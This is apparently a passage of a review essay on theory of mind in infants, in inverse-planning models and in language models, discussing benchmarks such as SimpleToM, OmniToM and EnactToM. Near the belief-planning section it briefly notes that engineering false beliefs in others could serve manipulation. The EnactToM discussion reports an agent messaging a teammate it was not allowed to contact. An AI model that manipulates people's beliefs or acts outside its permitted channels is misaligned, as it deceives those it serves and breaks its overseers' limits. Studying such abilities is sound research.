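The model in which walking costs nothing did badly because effort reveals how much someone wants a thing. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from early childhood, assume that others weigh rewards against costs. If a plan $\pi$ leads through a series of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to an outcome $o$, its utility is

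$$U(\pi) = R(o) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} C(a_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost, both of which can differ from person to person. An observer assumes that people usually choose the plan with the highest utility and do nothing if every plan would cost more than it is worth.

Suppose the pepper is beside a diner's plate, and reaching for it takes 1 unit of effort. If she takes it, the observer learns only that it is worth more than 1 unit to her. If she crosses the room for it, which takes 5 units, it must be worth more than 5. Not taking the pepper sets an upper limit on its value. If she leaves it across the room, the observer learns only that it is worth less than 5 to her, but if she leaves it beside her plate, it must be worth less than 1.

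Five-year-olds make similar inferences. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed children a puppet that chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet took each treat once, yet children said it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers and another liked both treats equally. The crackers were on a high box, the cookies were on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

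Two-year-olds may apply the same reasoning to helpfulness. They watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several tries. When both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the less skilled one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

The idea may also apply to infants. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* cites evidence that three-month-olds look longer when an agent takes an unnecessarily long path, and that ten-month-olds infer how much an agent values a goal from the slopes it will climb to reach it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues caution that nobody has yet separated the length of a path from the time and effort it takes, so infants' expectations may be narrower than a general sense of how demanding an action is.

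The naive utility calculus describes how people expect others to act. Economists have long known that people often do not maximise utility, so a machine that used the calculus could judge a person as an onlooker would and still be wrong.

### Working back to the reward

The DQN that played Frostbite received a score and searched for actions that raised it, a method called reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and infers a score that they would raise. Engineers use it to predict where pedestrians are heading so that a robot can avoid them. A machine can also use the inferred score as its own goal, so its designers don't have to write out everything that people value.

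Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, argues that theory of mind is inverse reinforcement learning, except that the observer has to infer the person's beliefs about the world along with the reward. The two are hard to separate, so an observer has to consider several explanations for the same behavior. A friend who does not turn up for coffee may have lost track of time, mistaken the date or gone to the café's other branch. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat the inferred reward as a goal, a desire or an intention.

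Another approach is to train a network to predict behaviour directly, without a planner. The best-known early example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compresses an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers that summarises its character, then combines this summary with the current scene to predict what the agent will do. Such a network is fast once trained, because it does not have to solve a planning problem for each hypothesis. But Jara-Ettinger reports that the best neural system when he wrote needed 32 million training examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, equivalent to almost 175,000 labelled examples for each day of the baby's life.

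### Eleven-month-olds and three networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests that infants and machines can both take. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave six of the benchmark's tasks to 58 infants aged about 11 months, in 288 online sessions, and to three networks based on ToMnet's design. In each task, eight videos show a simple shape moving around a grid in a consistent way. Two test videos follow, one with an expected ending and one with an unexpected ending. The researchers measured the infants' looking time and the networks' largest prediction error in any frame.

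| Unexpected ending | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places, and the agent goes to the one it had ignored | Looked longer | Not surprised; one expected it to return to the old place |
| The familiar agent, not a new one, changes its choice of object | No clear difference | No difference |
| The agent changes its choice although its usual object is within reach | No difference | One reacted, probably for another reason |
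| An efficient agent still makes a detour after its obstacle has gone | Looked longer | Reacted more strongly than infants |
| An agent that has always made needless detours makes another | No clear difference | No reaction |
| The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No difference | Reacted, but only if the barrier was missing |

The clearest difference is in the first task. Infants expected the agent to want an object, while the networks either predicted that it would go to a place or made no prediction. Stojnić and colleagues also calculated the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants', which ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. A model that always registered no surprise would have been closer, at 0.14.

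They also conclude that infants expect efficient behaviour even from agents that have been inefficient before. The evidence is thin, because the infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient agent's detour, and the conclusion depends on finding no significant difference between this task and the one with an efficient agent.

Infants showed the expected pattern on only two of the six tasks, so a machine that passed all six would not resemble them. Some of their failures may come from the test itself. The key, for instance, was a tool they had never seen.

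*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applied inverse planning to the benchmark. Its model is hierarchical, which means it treats an agent's behaviour in all the videos as the product of lasting traits, such as a preference for one object. It can therefore learn about a new agent from eight examples, where a network might need thousands. Stojnić and colleagues agree that inverse planning has worked on similar tasks, but point out that videos don't come with their agents and objects labelled, so something has to find them before the planning can start. The three networks did work from the images, but their design dates from 2018 and their results are a poor guide to how a network trained in 2026 would do.

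### Plans within plans

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every combination of goal and beliefs. When the person is uncertain about the world, exact planning is intractable in general, and even the food-truck study used approximate methods. Its second experiment had only 24 possible arrangements, counting which carts were closed. Ten objects on a dinner table can be arranged in ten billion ways if each can be in any of ten places and objects can share a place.

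The problem grows faster when people reason about each other. To predict whether a guest will pass the salt, the robot may need to work out what the guest thinks the diner wants. If each person has 20 possible combinations of goal and beliefs, there are 400 to consider when one person models another, and 8,000 with a further layer. Jara-Ettinger suggests training a network to generate a few likely explanations quickly, then refining them with a full planning model.

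The observer also needs a list of possible goals and beliefs. In the experiments, the researchers provided the options, such as three letters in a maze or three trucks, but in everyday life nobody does. An onlooker who sees Sally sip from a coffee cup and spit out the drink may realise that she did not know the cup contained leftover wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Yet standard models, according to Jara-Ettinger, can assess only complete descriptions of what someone believes. He proposes that a model should start by assuming that other people's beliefs match its own, then look for the few differences that matter.

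Desires are also more complicated than a preference for one truck over another. Someone may want coffee only after eating, or want coffee with sugar but neither alone. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* argues that a model must represent more of a person's mind to predict subtle social emotions than to explain their actions.

Finally, people make systematic mistakes. Suppose a woman wants to take a pill with dinner but keeps forgetting. A robot assumes that she takes it 90% of the time if she wants to and 10% of the time if she does not. Starting from even odds, after three missed evenings it estimates a probability of about 0.1% that she wants the pill. It might then clear the pills away when it should remind her. Softmax noise does not help, because it treats each missed pill as an independent accident. The robot also needs the hypothesis that she wants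 the pill but is forgetful, and someone has to supply it.

One way to generate such hypotheses is to model the limits on people's thinking. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviews work that treats biases and rules of thumb as good solutions for a mind with limited time and computing power. A planner with limited memory would sometimes forget the pill, and an observer who inverted that planner could recognise that a person had forgotten it. But a system built to match human observers might do better without modelling these limits because, as Baker and colleagues point out in the food-truck study, people may expect others to be more rational than they really are.

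### Language models that propose or predict

Recent systems use a language model for the parts of inverse planning that researchers once supplied by hand. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to generate hypotheses about what the agent may want or believe, then weighs them with Bayes' rule. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) goes further and builds a new model of the agent for each situation. Because people often write about forgotten pills, a language model might well include forgetting among the possible explanations even if no programmer had thought of it.

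A language model can also replace the planner. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), it estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and the system adds up the evidence over time. To compare two goals $g_1$ and $g_2$, given beliefs $b_t$ at each step, one can calculate

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(a_t \mid g_1,b_t)}{P(a_t \mid g_2,b_t)}.$$

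For the diner, each step left adds $\log(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$ to the log odds in favour of the kitchen. Two steps add 1.96, which gives odds of about 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.88, as before.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies this approach to a person and a robot who build something together while seeing the target from different sides. For each structure the person might be trying to build, a language model predicts what the person would do. The system then compares these predictions with what the person has done so far and gives each structure a probability. It uses these probabilities to plan the robot's moves and to talk to the person.

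This avoids an explicit search through plans, and a language model's predictions can reflect how people behave as well as how they ought to. The drawback is that the probabilities no longer follow from a stated theory of rational action, so their accuracy depends on the language model's estimates. If it put the chance of the diner stepping left when heading for the front door at 0.7 instead of 0.3, two steps left would give the kitchen a probability of only 0.57. Bayes' rule cannot correct the estimate or add a missing goal. If the diner is going to fetch her coat from the hall, but the list contains only the kitchen and the front door, those two probabilities will still add up to 1.

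## What language models know about other minds, and whether they use it

A system that uses a language model to estimate how likely a diner is to step left depends on what the model has learned about people. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much models have learned, at first mainly about whether they can say what someone believes. Many newer tests check whether a model uses that belief when it predicts what the person will do, or when it has to act itself.

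### The transparent bag

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models stories like this one. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside and reads the label. When GPT-3.5 was given the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" to complete, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. It also correctly predicted that Sam would see popcorn when she opened the bag. Kosinski concluded that such models could pass these tasks about as well as nine-year-olds.

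In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the story that left Sam with no reason to expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe there was chocolate.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
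| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman also changed a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 had correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. But in Ullman's version, where both men left and came back, it gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat, also thought it was in the basket. The model had probably learned how such stories usually end. In the transparent-bag story, it correctly predicted that Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating popcorn, but an accidental double space in the prompt was enough to change its answer to chocolate.

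Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a program gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 right and then fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story step by step to find where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that stating this explicitly removes many of the errors. If so, the models partly lacked knowledge about transparent containers, and Ullman's test of folk psychology was also a test of naive physics. This does not explain the errors in the version where Sam filled the bag herself.

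A correct answer is also hard to interpret when the test story is in the model's training data. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann point out that many of the stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. To avoid this problem, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks for a fuller study published in 2024. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

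Testing a model on new stories rules out memorised wording, but the model may still have learned the usual pattern of such stories, as the question about Mark suggests. Kosinski included control trials to detect reliance on simple rules of this kind. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls for researchers to test further explanations, such as associative learning, and to combine several kinds of evidence, as those who study animal minds do.

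Kosinski argued that either language models have theory of mind or the standard tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects this choice because he thinks it is reasonable to consider how a mind probably produces its answers, as well as the answers themselves. A four-year-old can pass without having read thousands of stories like those in the test, so passing can be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a language model.

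### One story and three questions

Explicit theory of mind is the ability to state correctly what someone knows, believes or wants when asked. Applied theory of mind is the ability to use this to predict behaviour, judge it or choose one's own action. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test both with the same short stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then gets three questions:

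1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Mary cannot see into the can, so she does not know about the mould. She will pay, and that is reasonable. The question about awareness tests explicit theory of mind, and the questions about behaviour and reasonableness test applied theory of mind. The stories leave out words like "see" and "notice", so the model has to infer what Mary knows from the situation, which includes the fact that a Pringles can is opaque.

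Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators judged valid. Here are the results for five of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
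| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15.3% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must have been making the same mistake repeatedly. Apparently it answered from the facts about the can and ignored what Mary knew, much as three-year-olds expect Maxi to look in the drawer. The same mistake appears in its explanation for one behaviour question, in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. In its step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake.

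The near-perfect scores on awareness may overstate how well the models understand the stories. The main character in every story is unaware, so the correct answer is always "no", and a model biased towards "no" will score well even if it hasn't understood the story. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness and 22.1% on behaviour. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* describes a similar problem with LLaMA2, which beat people at detecting faux pas, possibly because it was biased towards attributing ignorance.

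The question about reasonableness is also ambiguous. Someone might know that Mary is not to blame and still call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable. The behaviour question is not ambiguous in this way, so it is better evidence of a gap between explicit and applied theory of mind.

### Missing ability or unused knowledge

A model that gets the behaviour question wrong may be unable to work out how ignorance affects what people do, or it may be able to do so only when something draws its attention to Mary's ignorance. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models various kinds of help with SimpleToM. Without help, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of awareness questions and 28.9% of behaviour questions correctly. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state, its behaviour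 score rose to 63.2%.

If the model had no grasp of how ignorance affects behaviour, the reminder should have made little difference. At least part of the original failure therefore probably came from not using knowledge the model had. But the reminder closed only about half of the 70.5-point gap, and 63.2% is not far above guessing. The model may also lack some of the ability, or the reminder may be a poor way to bring it out.

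When Saxena and colleagues also showed the model a solved question from a similar story, its score on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the solved question had made the model consider Mary's point of view, both scores should have improved, so it may only have shown the model what sort of answer to give. The researchers caution that neither an improvement nor a remaining error proves whether the model had the knowledge to begin with.

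Reminders help larger models too. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on reasonableness. GPT-4o improved from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour but reached only 42.2% on reasonableness. Telling models to think step by step helped less, and it slightly lowered the behaviour score of Llama-3.1-405B. A model can reason through many steps without taking into account what Mary knows, as GPT-4o did with the snake.

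However, a reminder points out to the model that Mary's ignorance matters. In everyday life an onlooker has to notice this without being told, and doing so is a large part of applied theory of mind. The score without reminders is therefore the relevant one for a household robot, unless its designers make it write down what each person knows before it acts.

The three models that Saxena and colleagues tested are small, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models. The scores also depend on how researchers obtain the answers. Gu and colleagues had tested the same Llama-3.1-8B on the same stories and got 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on reasonableness. One likely reason for the difference is that Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while Gu and colleagues had the model write one. The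 gap also varies between tests. On OpenToM it was at most 8.5 points for all three models, and on DynToM one model did better on the applied questions.

A correct explicit answer does not guarantee that a model has kept track of who believes what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models list all the relevant beliefs in a story, including beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also list Bob as thinking that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should think she still believes it is in the box. In some cases, a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened in their absence.

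The best model at listing beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6% on a measure that combines the share of its beliefs that were in a reference list with the share of the reference beliefs it found. When models only had to classify beliefs from a given list, the best was right 86% of the time, but none exceeded 75% at judging who had access to the information. The 61.6% is approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches, and models' scores were 14 to 19 points higher with a different judge.

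Models also have trouble with beliefs that change. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, wrote conversations in which someone's beliefs change partway through. In one, a customer expects to book a table for the same day and then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The six models tested, all small or fairly old, were better at identifying what the customer believed after the correction than what they had believed before it.

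### Bringing about a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The model gets a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with, and it has to produce them by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without persuading anyone by talking. To give Sally a false belief about her marble, for example, it could put the marble in the basket while she watches, send her out, and then move the marble to the box. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve beliefs about other people's beliefs.

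The researchers created 120 goals for each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. They also made a question version of each task, which has a story where the goal is achieved and questions about who believes what. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages below, calculated from the study's counts, are for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

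| Model | Passed as questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Gemini and the two Claude models were much better at answering questions than at acting, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. It passed 74 tasks when it had to act but failed the same tasks when they were posed as questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting. Another possible reason is that a model can keep the sequence of events simple when it acts, while the questions are about a sequence that someone else produced.

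GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the human participants, whose success rate fell between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The participants were 40 people recruited online who had passed two basic tasks. The researchers excluded anyone who failed, since they would have been very unlikely to complete the harder tasks.

People's success rate varied less across the five settings than GPT-5's, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point compared with nearly five. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5 is more sensitive to context, because with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly four points at a success rate of 80%.

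The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and never act on their own. This isolates the ability to plan how to get someone to believe something, which would be as useful for manipulation as for teaching, but real people are less likely to follow the model's directions.

### Playing against an opponent who adapts

In a competitive game, the other player may be trying to predict what the model will do. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play two such games against computer programs. In the inspection game, the participant is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program playing the employer tried to anticipate how the employee would react to its choices, so a predictable employee did badly.

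Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 0.533 points a round, about the same as people (0.545). GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371 and shirked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move, its average rose to 0.556.

This looks like the effect of the reminder in SimpleToM, but a higher score does not prove that a model has begun to understand its opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when it made predictions first, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. It may have gained simply by varying its choices more, since people and models that switched more often tended to earn more.

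For the second game, rock-paper-scissors, the researchers programmed opponents with three depths of reasoning. The simplest did not try to anticipate the other player, the second did, and the third also allowed for the other player anticipating it. To win, a player has to reason exactly one step further than the opponent, so always reasoning as deeply as possible does not work.

GPT-5 adapted to all three opponents, while people showed clear adaptation only to the simplest. GPT-5 also scored higher than people against each opponent, with a larger lead against the more sophisticated ones. But people had only three seconds for each choice and believed they were playing another person, while GPT-5 could reason before every move. And the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules; a person might be harder to figure out.

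The researchers also fitted several models of decision-making to the choices in each game. In the inspection game, the same model best fitted both people and GPT-5, which is some evidence that they played in similar ways. In rock-paper-scissors, different models fitted them best, so GPT-5's higher score there does not mean that it reasoned like a very good human player.

### Households with few messages

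*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents, usually two or three, in a simulated home. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach the cabinet. The team succeeds if everything ends up where it should. The researchers write the goals with knowledge operators like those of epistemic logic, and at the end they ask the agents what their teammates know. Each task therefore gives separate scores for acting and answering.

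On the hard tasks, none of the seven models succeeded at any task in all three runs, although they answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to agents coordinating their knowledge poorly. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use first messaged a teammate it was not allowed to contact, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could reach. In another, an agent kept asking a teammate to do something in a room that the teammate could not enter. Poor navigation probably does not explain most of the failures, because the researchers had already removed tasks that agents could not complete even when they shared all the information.

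The gap between answering and acting disappears on the standard tasks, however.

| Average over the seven models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success at acting, per run | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Belief questions answered correctly | 19.1% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks, Gemini Flash did better at acting (42.5%) than at answering questions (27.5%). Oddly, models answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. The hard tasks are evidently hard to complete but not especially hard to answer questions about, so the 45% and the 0% together overstate how much better models generally are at stating beliefs than at using them.

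Models can fail to coordinate even when the task doesn't involve moving around a house. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) give two players a profession each and the same four words, and the players must choose the same word without communicating. This requires a Schelling point, an option that each player chooses because they expect the other to choose it. Suppose one player is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If both know each other's professions, they should choose "salt", which suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, they should choose "anchor", because the baker can work out that the sailor has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, the best choice is "time", a common word unrelated to either profession.

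Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always found the expected word when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless the prompt told it to reflect on what the other player knew. Most of the 14 models succeeded only about 20–30% of the time when only one player knew, often because that player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, players usually chose a word related to their own profession, as if the other player knew what that profession was.

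### Why the results disagree

GPT-5 passed about 80% of the belief-planning tasks, while every model scored 0% on EnactToM's hard tasks. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because EnactToM requires three successes in a row. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would manage that only about 51% of the time, if the attempts were independent. On EnactToM's hard tasks, models succeeded in 3% to 8% of single runs. Even at 8%, the chance of three successes in a row is about one in 2,000, and the reported margins of error imply that each score covered only about 40 tasks, so a result of zero was almost certain. The zero scores do show that these agents are unreliable, but they add very little to the single-run figures.

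The researchers also chose their tasks differently. Slater and colleagues combined a fixed set of basic goals without regard to which ones models found difficult. Juneja and colleagues had a coding agent write new tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed. Low scores on that set are therefore to be expected. The hard set is useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not show how often a robot would fail at ordinary household tasks.

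The tasks also differ in how much the model can find out. In the belief-planning tasks, the model directs everyone's movements, so it can control who sees what. In rock-paper-scissors, it sees the result of every round and can revise its view of the opponent. An agent in EnactToM sees only part of the home, and by the time it discovers that a teammate lacked some fact, the team may have no messages left. So it has to keep track of who knows what from the start, which models often got wrong in OmniToM even when given the whole story.

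The age of the models does not explain the disagreement, because EnactToM included GPT-5.4, which is newer than the GPT-5 that did well at planning and in the games. But the results may understate what current models can do with other minds. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models in any of these tests, and both came before GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than its predecessors on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Researchers can check this by running the same SimpleToM stories and belief-planning tasks on newer models. EnactToM's scores will be harder to compare over time, because its designers plan to add new tasks based on what the latest models get wrong. Models could therefore keep improving and still score close to zero on its newest tasks.

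## Situations that need both kinds of knowledge

The stories about Mary's crisps and Sam's popcorn depend on whether someone can see into a container, so they test naive physics as well as folk psychology. Physical knowledge also helps people judge how much someone wants something and whether an action was intentional.

### A ball behind a wall

Suppose a girl can have either a blue ball on the grass beside her or a red ball behind a wall. She climbs over the wall and takes the red ball. Her effort suggests how much she wanted it.

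Let $D$ be how much more the red ball is worth to her than the blue one, and suppose an onlooker starts with four equally likely possibilities: she strongly prefers blue ($D=-3$), slightly prefers blue ($-1$), slightly prefers red ($1$) or strongly prefers red ($3$). Let $h$ be the extra effort of getting the red ball, at 1 unit for every 25 cm of wall. If the wall is in front of the blue ball instead, $h$ is negative. The softmax rule from inverse planning, with $\beta=1$, gives

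$$P(\text{takes red} \mid D,h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(D-h)}}.$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities below after she takes the red ball.

| Position of the wall | She prefers red | She strongly prefers red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m high, in front of the red ball | 98% | 83% |
| 50 cm high, in front of the red ball | 95% | 69% |
| No wall | 84% | 48% |
| 50 cm high, in front of the blue ball | 66% | 34% |
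| 1 m high, in front of the blue ball | 54% | 27% |

Before she moved, the two probabilities were 50% and 25%. If the higher wall is in front of the blue ball, her choice reveals almost nothing, because she might have taken the red ball just to avoid climbing.

The onlooker needs naive physics to judge how much effort it takes to cross the wall. The wall is hard to cross because the girl has to lift her own weight, whereas a metre-wide strip of bricks laid flat on the ground would take her only a step or two. An onlooker who mistook the metre-high wall for a line painted on the grass would put the chance of a strong preference at 48% instead of 83%, even while reasoning correctly about how people choose.

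Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants judge how much someone values a goal by the effort they will make to reach it. Their 80 infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach one target but refuse a medium one. For another target, the character jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It then stood on level ground between the two targets and went to one of them. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps.

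| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, less valued target chosen | Looking time, more valued target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach. The character had accepted and refused each target equally often, so counting its visits would not have revealed a preference. The ramps controlled for distance and speed, and the gaps removed any difference in height. These controls address Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' earlier caution about path length.

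Each experiment alone gives modest evidence, but the three agree. However, infants had first seen a ball roll into each gap and shatter, so they may have seen a wide gap as more dangerous rather than more tiring. Liu and colleagues also do not know whether infants think of an action's difficulty as felt effort, which would belong to folk psychology, or as physical force or work.

### What someone can see and what she meant to do

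A household robot cannot assume that a diner sees everything in front of her. Suppose her eyes are 45 cm above the table and an opaque jug, 25 cm tall, stands 60 cm away. Her line of sight over the jug drops 1 cm for every 3 cm across the table, so it passes almost 5 cm above a 12 cm glass standing 25 cm behind the jug, and she cannot see the glass. If she stands up, her eyes are about 85 cm above the table, the line drops 1 cm for every centimetre across, and she can see the whole glass. If the robot moved the glass there while she was at the door, she might notice it as she came back, but not if she sat down without looking.

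Physical causes also help to separate an accident from an intended act. Suppose the diner reaches for the salt and knocks a glass over. An onlooker thinks there was a 1% chance that she wanted to, and that she would certainly have succeeded if she had. If the glass was directly in her way, a careless reach might hit it 20% of the time. The probability that she did it on purpose is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 5\%.$$

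If the only change is that the glass stood well to one side, where a careless reach would hit it one time in a thousand, the probability is about 91%.

Written tests usually leave this inference out. *Moral dynamics* (2021), which grounds moral judgement in both intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, observes that research on moral judgement has traditionally relied on short stories that state what a person did and thought. A reader who is told that she "accidentally" knocked the glass over doesn't have to infer this from the position of her arm.

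Infants seem to expect people's actions to obey at least one physical rule. *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (2022) reports that three-month-olds show surprise when a person reaches for an object and it changes without being touched. Folk psychology may also affect how people understand physical events. Rose argues in *Mentalizing Objects* that people naturally look for intentions and purposes even in events that involve no agent.

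### Two systems or one

Many researchers have nevertheless concluded that folk psychology and naive physics are separate systems in the mind. Infants have different expectations about agents and objects, and partly different brain regions process social and physical information. Autistic people can have selective difficulty with social reasoning, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, can have selective difficulty with physical reasoning. Some researchers propose that the two ways of thinking compete.

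Liu, Outa and Karakose-Akbiyik (2024), in *Naive psychology depends on naive physics*, accept that each system is specialised but argue that the two are not independent, because folk psychology cannot explain people's actions without physical information. They cite studies in which five-month-olds treat people as solid, as well as the experiments with barriers, ramps and gaps. In adults, brain regions that respond to physical reasoning also carry information about how actions unfold. They add that people with autism or Williams syndrome can still judge what someone intends and can see.

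They distinguish four possible arrangements:

- Each system works alone, and a later process combines their results.
- Folk psychology has its own separate store of physical knowledge.
- The systems exchange finished results.
- Each system can also use the other's intermediate steps.

They reject the first, but the example of the girl and the wall does not rule it out. One system could estimate the effort, another could identify her goal, and a later process could infer her preference. Whether that later process counts as part of folk psychology is partly a matter of definition.

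The 2024 article makes two predictions that would provide better evidence if tested, but it does not test them. If the systems share information, people who are good at physical reasoning should also be good at judging effort and what others can see, but no better at reading emotions from faces. If each system can use the other's intermediate steps, judgements that need both systems should be as fast as judgements that need only one. Under the first arrangement, judgements that need both should be slower. A later article by the same three researchers and a fourth, *How physical information is used to make sense of the psychological world* (2026), describes the systems as "distinct but interacting" and adds that people use physical knowledge to judge how much danger someone is in.

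### Specialised neurons in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) reported a similar division in artificial networks. The researchers gave six language models 46 tasks, each made up of minimal pairs, in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. One physical pair is about whether a rubber duck or an iron chain will float, and one social pair is about how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

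To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers gave every neuron $i$ a score,

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

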